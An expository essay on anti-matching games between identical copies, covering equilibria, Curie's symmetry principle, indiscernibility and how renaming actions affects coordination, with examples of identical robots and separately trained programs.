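# Anti-matching games between identical copies: why players who cannot be told apart struggle to act differently

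## The two games and the player who faces a copy

An anti-matching game is a game for two players in which both win if they choose different actions and both lose if they choose the same one. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, this is one of the simplest coordination problems because both players want the same thing. It becomes much harder when the players are exact copies who decide in the same way, have the same internal state and see the same things, because copies normally act alike. Decision theory, the study of what a rational agent should choose, is also relevant, since a player who knows it faces a copy knows a great deal about the other player before either has moved.

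The standard version uses pennies. Two players sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each lays a penny on the table, heads up or tails up. In the matching game, both players get 1 if the pennies show the same face and 0 otherwise. In the anti-matching game, both get 1 if the faces differ and 0 if they match. In a payoff table for either game, one player picks the row and the other picks the column. Each cell needs only one number because both players always receive the same amount, which makes these common-payoff games.

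The matching game:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | 0 |
| **Tails** | 0 | 1 |

The anti-matching game, which machine-learning papers call the XOR game:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 0 | 1 |
| **Tails** | 1 | 0 |

The two games are nearly the same on paper, since swapping the names of heads and tails for only one player turns either table into the other. But they are very different for a player who faces a copy.

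### How a copy reasons

Suppose a player knows that the other player is its exact copy, in a room exactly like its own, and that neither has any source of chance. Any reasoning that leads the player to choose heads will lead the copy to choose heads too, and the same goes for tails. So only the two cells in which their actions match, heads–heads and tails–tails, are possible.

In the matching game, both of those cells have a payoff of 1, so the player is certain to win. Its reason for choosing can be arbitrary. If it picks heads because heads comes before tails in the dictionary, the copy will pick heads for the same reason.

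In the anti-matching game, the payoff is 0 whether the player chooses heads or tails, because the copy makes the same choice. Reversing its first inclination doesn't help the player, since the copy has the same inclination and reverses it too. Understanding the problem doesn't help either, because the copy understands it equally well and draws the same conclusion.

A stranger is less predictable than a copy, which makes the matching game harder and the anti-matching game easier. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026) deals with players who have no prior leaning towards either of two actions. In a single round without communication, the only strategy free of such a leaning is to choose each action with probability one half. Two strangers who play this way match or differ equally often, so each penny game is worth ½ to them. If a copy replaces the stranger and the players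 still have no source of chance, the matching game is worth 1 and the anti-matching game is worth 0.

Exact copies can gain a lot in matching problems. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two players each name a colour. Each player gets 12 points if both name the same one of three colours, 10 if both name red, and nothing if they name different colours. Players with no basis for telling the three 12-point colours apart would match only a third of the time if they chose among them, for an average of 4 points, so they do best to name red. Exact copies could get 12 points each, because whichever of the three colours one of them chose, for whatever reason, the other would choose too.

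### Strategies and equilibria

Much of the vocabulary for stating this exactly comes from John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), which laid out a theory of players who act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions. A pure strategy is a definite action, such as "heads". A mixed strategy gives a probability to each action, such as 0.7 to heads and 0.3 to tails.

If the row player shows heads with probability *p* and the column player, independently, with probability *q*, then their pennies differ with probability

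*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

This is each player's expected payoff in the anti-matching game. In the matching game the expected payoff is 1 minus that amount.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player could do better by changing only their own. In the anti-matching game, heads for the row player and tails for the column player is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would get 0 instead of 1. If both play heads, either player could get 1 instead of 0 by switching alone, so that is not an equilibrium.

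A two-player game is symmetric if both players have the same actions and the payoff for playing one action against another does not depend on which seat a player occupies. Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013) write this condition in *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I* as *u*₁(*s*, *t*) = *u*₂(*t*, *s*) for every pair of actions *s* and *t*. Both penny games are symmetric. In the anti-matching game, for example, heads against tails earns 1 from either seat. Despite its name, the textbook game of Matching Pennies is a different game, and it is not symmetric because one player wins if the pennies agree and the other wins if they differ.

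An outcome is symmetric if both players do the same thing (heads–heads) and asymmetric if they do not (heads–tails). Similarly, a pair of strategies is symmetric if both players use the same strategy. Symmetric strategies can produce an asymmetric outcome. For example, if each player shows heads with probability one half, the result can still be heads–tails. In the anti-matching game, the rules treat the players alike, but every winning outcome is asymmetric.

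The anti-matching game has three equilibria. Suppose the column player shows heads with probability *q*. The row player then earns 1 − *q* from heads and *q* from tails. If *q* is below one half, heads is strictly better, so the row player always shows heads, and the column player's best reply is always to show tails. This gives the equilibrium heads–tails. If *q* is above one half, the same argument gives tails–heads. If *q* is exactly one half, the row player earns ½ either way and is willing to play any mixture, but the column player is willing to mix evenly only if the row player does too, so in the third equilibrium both players mix evenly.

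| Row player | Column player | Payoff to each | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Tails | 1 | No |
| Tails | Heads | 1 | No |
| Heads with probability ½ | Heads with probability ½ | ½ | Yes |

The matching game also has three equilibria: heads–heads and tails–tails, each worth 1, and the even mixture, worth ½. All three are symmetric between the players. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one symmetric equilibrium, but his theorem does not show how good that equilibrium is. In the anti-matching game, the symmetric equilibrium is worth half as much as either of the others.

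### Why copies cannot simply pick a pure equilibrium

Copies need more than the advice to take one of the equilibria worth 1, which would be enough for two people who could talk beforehand. The equilibrium "heads–tails" assigns heads to the row player and tails to the column player, but neither copy knows which player it is, because the row and column labels exist only in the table and correspond to nothing in the two rooms.

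Stein and colleagues argue that when players are independent instances of one decision-making agent, or "clones", and choose independently, we should expect a symmetric Nash equilibrium. The set-up contains no means of symmetry breaking, meaning nothing that leads players who start out alike to act differently. They illustrate this with an anti-matching game whose two actions are "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob". Two people called Alice and Bob, who know each other's names, should win easily by each giving the correct name. Two friends who are both called Alice may still manage it if both know that only one of them has the middle name Roberta. The third pair are strangers from a large conference of game theorists named Alice. They are in separate rooms, and each is told only that her opponent is attending the same conference, so nothing they know helps them choose different actions.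 The payoff table is the same in all three cases, so the difficulty comes from what the players know about themselves and each other.

If players choose between the good equilibria by each aiming for the one that is best for themselves, both can do badly, as in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each may swerve or drive on. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, both get 0 if both swerve; if only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1; if neither does, both get −10. Like the anti-matching game, Chicken has two pure equilibria, with one driver swerving in each. If each driver aims for the equilibrium that is best for them, both drive on and both get −10. In the symmetric equilibrium, each swerves with probability 0.9 and has an expected payoff of −0.1 (they print 0.1, but their payoffs imply the minus sign).

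In the anti-matching game, that rule doesn't single out either pure equilibrium, since both give every player a payoff of 1. Without a source of chance, no other rule will work for exact copies either. Both copies apply the same rule to the same facts, so if one chooses heads, the other does too.

Equilibrium is also an awkward tool for analysing copies. Stein and colleagues point out in a footnote that even a symmetric equilibrium only has to be robust to one player deviating alone, not to both deviating in the same way at once. Heads–heads is not an equilibrium because a player who switched alone would gain. But an exact copy cannot act on that incentive, because if it reasons its way from heads to tails, so does the other, and the pair moves from one losing cell to the other. Much of the argument over copies in decision theory is about whether a rational copy should nevertheless reason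 as though the other player's choice will stay fixed.

The other player can be the same agent at a different time. Tewolde and colleagues find no sharp distinction between several copies of one agent, symmetric players who follow a symmetric strategy, and a single agent who cannot remember having faced the same choice before. For example, a person might have to say "heads" or "tails" on Monday and again on Tuesday, winning only if the answers differ, without knowing on either day whether it is the first or second time. That person is playing the anti-matching game alone and has the same problem as the copies.

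Copies are left with the symmetric equilibrium, which is worth ½, and they can play it only if each has a source of randomness whose outcome can differ from the other's.

### A doorway and two charging bays

Two people who reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides are playing a version of the anti-matching game. Each can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, both soon get through. If both go, they collide, and if both wait, nobody moves. In the familiar shuffle, both step forward, both stop, and both step forward again. Copies would repeat this indefinitely, but people get out of it because they differ in some way, such as one being a little closer to the door, carrying a tray, or slower to start again.

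Machines running the same software are better approximations of identical copies. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) use an example with two robots that start together in a middle zone, with one charging bay to the left and one to the right. Each bay can serve one robot at a time, and each robot must choose without knowing the other's choice. The task succeeds only if they go to different bays. Robots with different strategies may fail by choosing the same bay. Qi and colleagues argue that identical robots fail every time, because in a symmetric scene they make the same decision at the same moment and arrive at the same bay. This argument applies to strategies that map a situation to one definite action, which is how Qi and colleagues define an individual strategy. It would not apply to a robot that could toss its own coin.

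They also describe two identical cars that meet in a narrow corridor, where one has to pull into a waiting lane to let the other pass. They cite reports of self-driving cars from a single company blocking one another at narrow intersections and in parking lots, and attribute the deadlocks to the cars' shared strategy. That is plausible, though cars from the same company are much less alike than exact copies, since they see different stretches of road and carry different passengers to different places. These differences could decide who waits if the software uses them.

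So we need to settle what must be the same for two players to be indistinguishable, and whether that includes their surroundings. We also need to settle what would separate them, perhaps a coin for each to flip, a message, a memory of earlier rounds, a number that only one of them carries, or a signal from someone outside. Finally, we need to ask what a rational player should do when it has none of these, or can't tell whether it has them, but must still put its penny on the table.

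## What it means that two players cannot be told apart

Two players can be copies of each other in stronger or weaker senses. Whether they must show the same side of the penny depends on whether their surroundings also match, and whether they are identical or only seem identical to themselves.

### Four grades of sameness

The weakest requirement is that both players run the same program. They then give the same answer to the same input, apart from any random step, but their inputs may differ. Suppose the program is "heads before noon, tails after noon", and one player is in London and the other in Tokyo. At nine in the morning London time, the London player shows heads and the Tokyo player, whose clock is eight or nine hours ahead, shows tails, so they win the anti-matching game even though they run the same program.

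If the players also have the same internal state and observations, they are exact copies and must act alike if their program has no random step. But if the program has each player toss a coin, the two coins can land differently, because neither the program nor what the players have seen so far determines how they land.

A stricter requirement is that the players and their surroundings are in the same complete physical state. If each player tosses a coin, the coins, the hands that toss them and the air they fall through are then also identical. If the laws of nature are deterministic, both coins land the same way up, so the players can't use them to act differently.

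Players may also be the same only as far as they can tell. Every check that either can make on itself or its room gives the same result in both rooms, but there may be differences that neither can detect, such as a slightly warmer wall or a worn memory chip. The players may still act differently, since the worn chip might make one of them output "tails" after choosing "heads". But their planning is limited, because any rule that refers only to what they can observe gives both the same instruction.

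| What is the same | What can still differ | Must the actions match? |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Internal state, observations, surroundings, chance events | No |
| Program, internal state and observations | Unobserved surroundings, chance events | Yes, if the program has no random step |
| Complete physical state, including surroundings | Chance events, if the laws of nature allow them | Yes, if the laws are deterministic and treat both players alike |
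| Everything the players can detect | Anything they cannot detect | No, but neither can plan on an undetected difference to tell it which action to take |

### Can two things be alike in every quality?

Complete physical sameness between two players may seem impossible. Leibniz held that no two distinct things are exactly alike, a principle philosophers call the identity of indiscernibles. If that principle is necessarily true, perfect copies in perfectly matching surroundings would not be two players.

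The best-known counterexample comes from Black (1952), *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, a dialogue between a defender of the principle and a sceptic. The sceptic imagines a universe containing only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile in diameter, with the same temperature, colour and so on. Whatever is true of one is true of the other, including its distance from a sphere just like itself. The defender wants to call one of them "a" and reason about it. The sceptic objects that nobody can pick out one of the spheres "by just thinking". A traveller could arrive and put a red mark on one, but that would change the universe.

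Exact copies are in the same position when they try to decide which of them should play heads, and they would need something like the traveller's red mark.

Black's sceptic then imagines a richer universe in which everything on one side of a plane has a duplicate on the other side, so that when a man marries, his twin marries the bride's twin. When the sceptic suggests that the twins might begin to behave differently, the defender objects, "You can't have your universe and change it too", and the sceptic withdraws the remark. In the dialogue, the twins keep acting alike because the sceptic has stipulated a symmetrical universe. Whether a universe that merely starts out symmetrical must stay that way depends on its laws.

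The defender also points out that a mirror-image Napoleon would have his heart on the wrong side. The sceptic switches to a universe duplicated through a central point, where he says twins would have the same handedness. This doesn't work in three dimensions, because reflection through a point also turns a right hand into a left hand. A half-turn about an axis would preserve handedness. We can picture the two penny rooms back to back, each matching the other after a half-turn about a vertical line between them.

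The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* reports several attempts to save the principle. Ian Hacking noted that the two spheres could be redescribed as one sphere in a curved space, where a traveller who leaves the sphere arrives back at it. John O'Leary-Hawthorne redescribed them as one sphere in two places at once. Robert Adams gave the main reply to Hacking. If one of the spheres had a small scratch, there would clearly be two. To hold that there would be only one without the scratch, we would have to believe that the scratch affects the shape of space.

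The reply seems strong, but the outcome of the penny games doesn't depend on it. If the redescription is right, there is one player with one penny, which cannot differ from itself, so the player still loses the anti-matching game.

A more practical objection is that ordinary objects are never exactly alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that things like rocks and trees are so complex that some slight physical difference always distinguishes them. This is presumably true of any two computers too, so real copies will usually be the same only as far as they can tell. The strict case is still useful because it shows exactly what must be missing for anti-matching to be impossible.

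### Why a symmetrical start stays symmetrical

Let *s* be the complete state of the eastern and western rooms at one moment. Let *X* be the operation that swaps their contents, moving everything in each room to the corresponding place in the other. A state is symmetrical if *X* leaves it unchanged, just as a half-turn leaves a square unchanged.

The argument has three premises:

- **Symmetrical start.** Exchanging the rooms leaves the starting state *s*₀ as it was: *X*(*s*₀) = *s*₀.
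- **Determinism.** Each state has only one possible future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* puts it roughly this way: given how things are at one time, natural law fixes how they go from then on. So there is a function *f* that gives the later state, *s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀).
- **Even-handed laws.** Exchanging the rooms and then letting time pass gives the same result as letting time pass and then exchanging them: *f*(*X*(*s*)) = *X*(*f*(*s*)) for every state *s*.

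Now exchange the rooms in the later state:

1. *X*(*s*₁) = *X*(*f*(*s*₀)), by determinism.
2. *X*(*f*(*s*₀)) = *f*(*X*(*s*₀)), because the laws are even-handed.
3. *f*(*X*(*s*₀)) = *f*(*s*₀), because the start is symmetrical.
4. *f*(*s*₀) = *s*₁, by determinism again.

So *X*(*s*₁) = *s*₁, and the later state is symmetrical too. The proof works for any length of time, so it covers the moment when both pennies are on the table. Suppose the eastern penny shows heads. After an exchange, the western penny shows heads, because it has taken on the eastern penny's position and condition. But the exchange changes nothing, so the western penny must have shown heads already.

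The proof doesn't mention the players' reasoning, so it holds however clever they are. A similar proof covers players who send each other messages.

### Curie's principle and its critics

This is a special case of a principle that the physicist Pierre Curie published in 1894. *Which Curie's Principle?* (Castellani and Ismael, 2015) quotes his statement that "the symmetry elements of the causes must be found in their effects". Curie was mainly interested in features that exist at the same time, such as the structure of a crystal and its electrical properties. In 1970, Alan Chalmers extended the principle to earlier and later states, and his proof takes the same steps as the one above.

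Curie added that the converse is false, since effects can be more symmetrical than their causes, as when players who differ both show heads. But if the premises hold, two players can end up with one head and one tail only if they differ in some way. In *Symmetries in Physics* (2003), Katherine Brading and Elena Castellani sum up the principle as the claim that an asymmetry cannot originate spontaneously.

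Castellani and Ismael use the principle to look for where an asymmetry came from. A frog's egg starts as a round cell in seemingly uniform fluid and becomes a highly structured animal. If its development is deterministic, then either the egg was less symmetrical than it looked, the environment introduced an asymmetry, or the laws of development are asymmetrical. Similarly, if supposed copies anti-match without using chance, then either they differed from the start, something outside introduced a difference, or the rules treated them differently.

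Norton (2016), in *Curie's Truism*, argues that Curie's principle is close to a tautology, and that whether it holds depends on what we choose to call the cause. For example, a body that starts out moving horizontally falls in a curve. If we count only the moving body as the cause, the principle fails, because the body is symmetrical around its line of motion and the downward curve is not. If we also count the gravitational field, the principle holds. Norton thinks neither choice is uniquely correct.

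That is a good objection to treating Curie's principle as a deep law of nature, but it hardly weakens the argument about pennies, which never uses the word "cause". Norton accepts that the conclusion follows by elementary logic wherever the premises hold. But his examples show that the premises need checking in each case. Determinism alone isn't enough, because a deterministic law could turn a symmetrical state into an asymmetrical one.

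*The simple failure of Curie's principle* (Roberts, 2013) gives a counterexample that involves time reversal, which amounts to playing a film of events backwards. A weight on a compressed spring is at rest at the moment of release, so reversing its motion at that moment changes nothing. A moment later the weight is moving, and reversing its motion does change its state, even though the laws allow the film to run either way.

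The proof fails for time reversal at the even-handedness step, because reversing the weight's motion and then letting time pass is not the same as letting time pass and then reversing the motion. Castellani and Ismael reply that time reversal isn't a symmetry in the sense relevant to the principle, while Roberts regards it as a symmetry by the standard definition. We don't have to settle this for the penny games, because exchanging two rooms doesn't reverse time, and Roberts shows that the principle holds for the class of transformations that includes such exchanges.

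### What happens without determinism

If the laws of nature include chance, the symmetry applies to probabilities and no longer to individual outcomes. Norton's example is a radioactive atom that is the same in every direction. When it decays, it ejects a particle in one direction, but every direction was equally likely.

For the copies, this means that heads–tails must have the same probability as tails–heads. Both outcomes win, so symmetry alone doesn't limit how often the copies can win. If each outcome had a probability of one half, they would win every time, and the laws would still be the same for both rooms. Whether this is possible depends on how chance events in the two rooms are related. With independent coins, the copies win at most half the time, but entangled particles can give correlated results in separate places.

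Murphy (2025), in *Haecceitism and Symmetry-Breaking*, imagines that each of Black's spheres has its own random tendency to go out of existence, so that one might outlast the other by a second. Murphy asks whether there is one way for that to happen or two, one for each sphere that could last longer, and argues that the answer depends on wider views about objects, time and causation. The answer doesn't affect the players' odds. With fair, unconnected coins, their chance of winning is ½ whether we count heads–tails and tails–heads as two outcomes with a probability of ¼ each or as a single outcome with a probability of ½.

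Laws can also be indeterministic without supplying probabilities. Norton describes a point mass resting at the top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow the mass to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment in any direction, without fixing how likely each outcome is. The full set of permitted motions is symmetrical, although no individual slide is. If copies were governed by laws like these, heads–tails would be possible only if tails–heads were too, but the players couldn't calculate their expected payoff from the laws.

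One kind of determinism is too weak for the proof. *Determinism and Asymmetry in General Relativity* (Manchak, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) discusses a perfectly round column standing on a perfectly round planet. A cone strikes the exact centre of the column's top, and the column buckles. It could have toppled in a different direction, but the laws fix its collapsed shape, so any two worlds that begin this way end up alike in every quality. In that sense, the future is determined.

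The equivalent for pennies would be a law in which one penny always shows heads and the other tails, but nothing determines which penny shows which. Copies would win every time, and anyone could predict "one head, one tail". The proof excludes such a law because the function *f* it uses must give a definite later state for each room.

Manchak and colleagues define a stronger kind of determinism, which the column doesn't satisfy. Roughly, if the beginnings of two worlds correspond, the same correspondence must extend to their whole histories. The two worlds can be the same world, so if exchanging the rooms leaves its past unchanged, some extension of that exchange must leave its future unchanged too. The symmetry argument needs this stronger determinism. Manchak and colleagues show that a large class of solutions to Einstein's equation for empty space satisfies it, so the requirement is not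 unusual.

Philosophers disagree about whether mathematics alone can settle questions such as whether swapping two identical particles produces a different world. Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall (2025), who use this example in *Deterministic Theories*, argue that it can if the theory is stated precisely enough to specify when two descriptions count as equivalent. For the copies, it is enough to specify that two outcomes count as the same only if they match in which action occurs in which room.

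### What happens if the laws are not even-handed

Norton sees nothing incoherent in a law that includes a preferred direction. The weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, distinguishes left from right, an effect known as parity violation. Roberts (2014), in *Curie's hazard*, connects the experimental discovery of this effect with failures of Curie's claim.

How this affects two copies depends on how their rooms are related. If the western room is a mirror image of the eastern one, a process involving the weak interaction could run differently in the two rooms. If the western room is the eastern one turned halfway round, the distinction between left and right applies equally in both. Gravity makes no difference either, because the turn doesn't change which way is down.

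An asymmetrical rule can often be redescribed as an asymmetrical starting state. Suppose pennies turn over whenever someone puts them down in the western room. We could call this a local law or look for a mechanism under the table. If there is a mechanism, the rooms were different from the start, just as the asymmetry in Norton's falling body can be attributed to a gravitational field. Whether the cause is a law or a mechanism, the copies would win the anti-matching game without choosing different actions or knowing why they won.

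### Differences that exist and differences a player can use

If the copies start in situations that are not exactly symmetrical, they may behave differently, but they may not be able to plan on it. Suppose an air current in the eastern room tips over a penny that would otherwise have landed heads up, and the players win the anti-matching game by accident. Neither knew about the air current, and both would have made the same plan without it. In the matching game, the same accident would have made them lose.

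A policy can use a difference only if the difference affects what the players observe. Let *π* be the deterministic policy that both copies follow, and let *o*₁ and *o*₂ be their observations, so the copies choose *π*(*o*₁) and *π*(*o*₂). If the observations are the same, the choices are too, even if the rooms differ in other ways. If the observations differ, a policy that assigns heads to *o*₁ and tails to *o*₂ wins.

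But the copies still have to pick a policy that works. Suppose each feels an equally strong draught, one from the left and the other from the right. "Heads if it comes from the left, otherwise tails" wins, while "heads if it is strong, otherwise tails" loses. The copies reason alike, so they will settle on the same policy, but unless they know how their draughts are likely to differ, they have no particular reason to choose the one that wins.

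A difference in how their surroundings are arranged can be easier for players to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on indiscernibles describes three identical spheres whose distances from one another are 3, 4 and 5 units. Each sphere has a different pair of distances to the other two. If the spheres were players who knew the layout and could measure these distances, each could work out its position and follow a shared rule that assigned a different action to each position. If all three were 2 units apart, measuring the distances would not help them tell their positions apart.

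Players can also exploit a difference too small for them to observe if an unstable process magnifies it. Suppose each room has a dial with a reading between 0 and 1, and the two readings differ by about a billionth. Every second, a machine doubles each reading and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 becomes 1.4 and then 0.4. At first, the gap between the readings also doubles each second. After about thirty seconds, it has grown roughly a billionfold and is comparable to the dial's full range.

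The players could agree to wait a minute, then show heads if the reading is below one half and tails otherwise. By then, the result depends on details of the original reading too fine for either player to detect. If those details are unrelated in the two rooms and heads and tails are equally likely, the dials behave like two independent fair coins. An ordinary coin toss works in much the same way, since tiny differences in the throw can change which face lands up.

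This works only if there is some difference to magnify. If the complete physical states are the same and the laws are deterministic and treat both players alike, the gap starts at zero, and doubling it leaves it at zero. If the rooms differ in a way the players can't detect, they can plan to use the dials without knowing what the difference is. But neither player can learn the other dial's reading from their own, so the plan wins only half the time.

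## Why renaming the actions matters for copies

The proof that copies in symmetrical rooms show the same face assumes that a penny showing heads in one room would still count as heads if someone moved it to the other. If the scoring doesn't work that way, exact copies can win the anti-matching game without any symmetry breaking, and can lose the matching game.

### How one renaming turns matching into anti-matching

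Take the matching game and change only the words that the column player uses, so that this player now calls heads "tails" and tails "heads". With the columns back in their usual order, the table is:

| | "Heads" (formerly tails) | "Tails" (formerly heads) |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 0 | 1 |
| **Tails** | 1 | 0 |

Game theorists call two games isomorphic if renaming the players and actions turns one into the other. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) defines this for games with many steps and hidden information. When the players make a single simultaneous choice, two games are isomorphic if we can pair their players one-to-one, and pair each player's actions one-to-one with their counterpart's, so that every combination of actions gives the same payoffs as the matching combination in the other game.

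Each player can have its own list of new names. For the penny games, we leave the row player's names alone and let *g* swap heads and tails for the column player. Then, for every pair of actions *a* and *b*,

*u*(matching; *a*, *b*) = *u*(anti-matching; *a*, *g*(*b*)).

The same renaming maps strategies from one game to the other without changing their expected payoffs, so the equilibria correspond too. Heads–heads in the matching game becomes heads–tails in the anti-matching game, tails–tails becomes tails–heads, and the even mixture stays the same. The games are equally easy for two people who know which player each of them is and can agree on a plan beforehand. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory selects one equilibrium for each game and requires the selection to be the same for isomorphic games. The idea, as Treutlein and colleagues explain, is that a solution should not depend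 on arbitrary labels.

The two penny games are the same game only if each player may rename its actions separately. If we swap heads and tails for both players at once, heads–heads becomes tails–tails, never heads–tails. *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (Lee, Abate and Wooldridge, 2025) uses this shared kind of renaming. It studies players who each choose one of several identical resources and have higher costs when others choose the same one. With two players and two resources, this is an anti-matching game. The paper calls the game action-symmetric because costs stay the same if we relabel the resources in the same way for everyone.

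### The pairing that copies bring with them

The payoff table doesn't show whether the players are copies. If they are, and neither has a source of chance, then whenever one player takes action *a*, its copy takes one particular action, *σ*(*a*). We call *σ* the pairing. Copies can reach only the cells (*a*, *σ*(*a*)) of the table.

With two actions there are two possible pairings. A straight pairing puts heads with heads and tails with tails, while a crossed pairing puts heads with tails and tails with heads. The copies' payoff depends on the game and the pairing together:

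| | Straight pairing | Crossed pairing |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching game** | 1 | 0 |
| **Anti-matching game** | 0 | 1 |

The pennies that turned over in the western room were an example of a crossed pairing. In a more ordinary example, each room has two buttons, but in one room the wires are swapped behind the wall. Both copies press the left button, and the scorekeeper receives one "heads" and one "tails". The copies win the anti-matching game even though, as far as they can tell, they have done the same thing.

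Now rename the column player's actions again, this time keeping track of the pairing. Suppose the copies start with the matching game and a straight pairing, so they earn 1. The renaming changes the table to the anti-matching one, but it also crosses the pairing, because the copy's reply to heads now has the name "tails". The copies still earn 1. In general,

*u*(anti-matching; *a*, *g*(*σ*(*a*))) = *u*(matching; *a*, *σ*(*a*)).

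So renaming the actions is harmless for copies too, provided that the renaming applies to everything that matters about the situation. Such a renaming moves the copies from the top left cell of the last table to the bottom right. Moving from the top left cell to the bottom left instead changes the scoring but leaves the copies as they were. This changes the situation they face, even though the payoff tables alone look the same as they would after a renaming.

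### Two walkers in a corridor

Two people meet in the middle of a north-south corridor that is just wide enough for them to pass. One is heading north and the other south. Each can step left or right. They pass if one ends up on the west side and the other on the east, and they block each other if both end up on the same side.

Suppose the southbound walker is an exact copy of the northbound one, rotated half a turn about a vertical line between them. The northbound walker's left is west, and the southbound walker's left is east. They will pass each other whether both step left or both step right, even though they have no way to act differently and haven't agreed which side to take.

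Now suppose the southbound walker is a mirror image of the northbound one, as though a mirror stood across the corridor. When the northbound walker steps west, so does the mirror twin. Changing sides doesn't help, because the twin changes sides too. The twin learned "left" and "right" in reverse, so both walkers call west "left" and would report that they stepped left. Only a process that distinguishes left from right, such as the weak interaction, could in principle get them past each other.

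For ordinary walkers, we can describe the corridor in terms of their own left and right:

| | Own left | Own right |
|---|---|---|
| **Own left** | pass | block |
| **Own right** | block | pass |

We can also describe it by compass direction:

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| **West** | block | pass |
| **East** | pass | block |

The first table is a matching game and the second is an anti-matching game, but both describe the same corridor, and neither is more correct. Half-turned copies win under either description because their pairing is straight (the same action) by their own left and right, and crossed (opposite actions) by the compass. Mirror twins always lose because their pairing is straight by the compass.

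If each walker carried a compass, the northbound walker would read "north" and the southbound one "south", so their observations would differ and they would no longer be exact copies.

In *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017) use a similar example in which two cars drive towards each other on a narrow street and each must swerve left or right. They argue that the drivers can't be sure of avoiding a collision by reasoning alone, but that a convention such as "always swerve right" would be enough. This is true of strangers, but half-turned copies don't need the convention because they share every habit. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that learn to avoid each other by practising together. Each training run settles on left or right at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

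A half-turn doesn't help at the narrow doorway, where each person can go or wait. It pairs "go" with "go" and "wait" with "wait", so copies still either collide or both wait. It could help the identical robots that Qi and colleagues describe, which always head for the same charging bay. This happens only if the same decision sends both robots to the same bay, as it would if they stood side by side facing the same way. If they started facing each other and each turned to its own left, they would go to different bays.

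A walker may not know which kind of copy it is facing. Say that the other walker is half-turned with probability *r* and mirrored with probability 1 − *r*, and that each walker steps to what it calls left with probability *p*, using its own coin. Half-turned copies pass if they choose the same word, and mirror twins pass if they choose different words, so the chance of passing is

*r*[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] + (1 − *r*)[2*p*(1 − *p*)] = *r* + 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*r*).

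If *r* is above one half, the last term can only lower the total, so the walkers do best by picking a side without tossing the coin, and they pass with probability *r*. If *r* is below one half, they do best by tossing a fair coin, and they pass with probability ½.

### Why Nash's theorem treats the two games alike

Nash's 1951 theorem about symmetric equilibria covers renaming actions as well as exchanging players. A symmetry of a game is any renaming of players and actions that leaves the game unchanged, and Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that all of its symmetries leave unchanged. Lee and colleagues treat the symmetric equilibrium as the baseline for players who can't communicate.

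Apart from leaving everything alone, the matching game has three symmetries. We can swap heads and tails for both players, exchange the players, or do both. The anti-matching game has exactly the same symmetries, because the winning cells of one game are the losing cells of the other, and any renaming that keeps the winning cells together also keeps the losing cells together. But the pure equilibria of the two games respect different symmetries:

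| Equilibrium | Unchanged if heads and tails swap? | Unchanged if the players exchange places? | Unchanged if both happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads–heads (matching) | No | Yes | No |
| Heads–tails (anti-matching) | No | No | Yes |
| Even mixture (either game) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tails–tails behaves like heads–heads, and tails–heads like heads–tails.

In both games, the only equilibrium that respects every symmetry is the half-half mixture, which is worth ½. If the row player shows heads with probability *p*, swapping heads and tails changes that probability to 1 − *p*. The strategy is unchanged only if *p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* must be ½, and the same goes for the column player.

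Copies do better than this in the matching game because they don't have to treat heads and tails alike. An arbitrary preference for heads breaks the symmetry between the actions in the same way in both rooms. The only symmetry the copies must respect is the one that exchanges the players according to their pairing. If the pairing is straight, only the players swap, which leaves heads–heads unchanged but not heads–tails. If the pairing is crossed, heads and tails swap too, which leaves heads–tails unchanged but not heads–heads.

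### Players who share no names for their actions

Copies lose their advantage in the matching game if they have no common names for their actions. Suppose each room has a red button and a blue button, and someone tosses a separate coin for each room to decide which colour counts as heads. Even if both copies prefer red, it is equally likely to count as the same action in both rooms or as different actions, so they win either the matching or the anti-matching game half the time.

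Researchers in machine learning have studied this problem because separately trained programs may learn incompatible strategies. In the lever game that Treutlein and colleagues describe, two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Programs that train together will learn to use one of the nine, but a program from another training run may have learned a different one. If two separately trained programs each use one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11.

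In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed an algorithm called other-play to deal with this. It scores a plan by randomly shuffling the interchangeable actions, separately for each player, and averaging the results. A plan in which both players pull a particular lever worth 1 scores 1/9, because the players usually end up pulling different levers after the shuffles. The lever worth 0.9 has no equivalent, so shuffling never moves it, and the plan to pull it scores 0.9. Other-play therefore chooses that plan. The colour-naming game has the same structure, and exact copies do better than other-play in both games.

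If we apply the other-play score to the penny games, the shuffles make each player equally likely to show either face, whatever the plan. Every plan therefore scores ½ in both games, the same result as for the buttons with randomly assigned colours.

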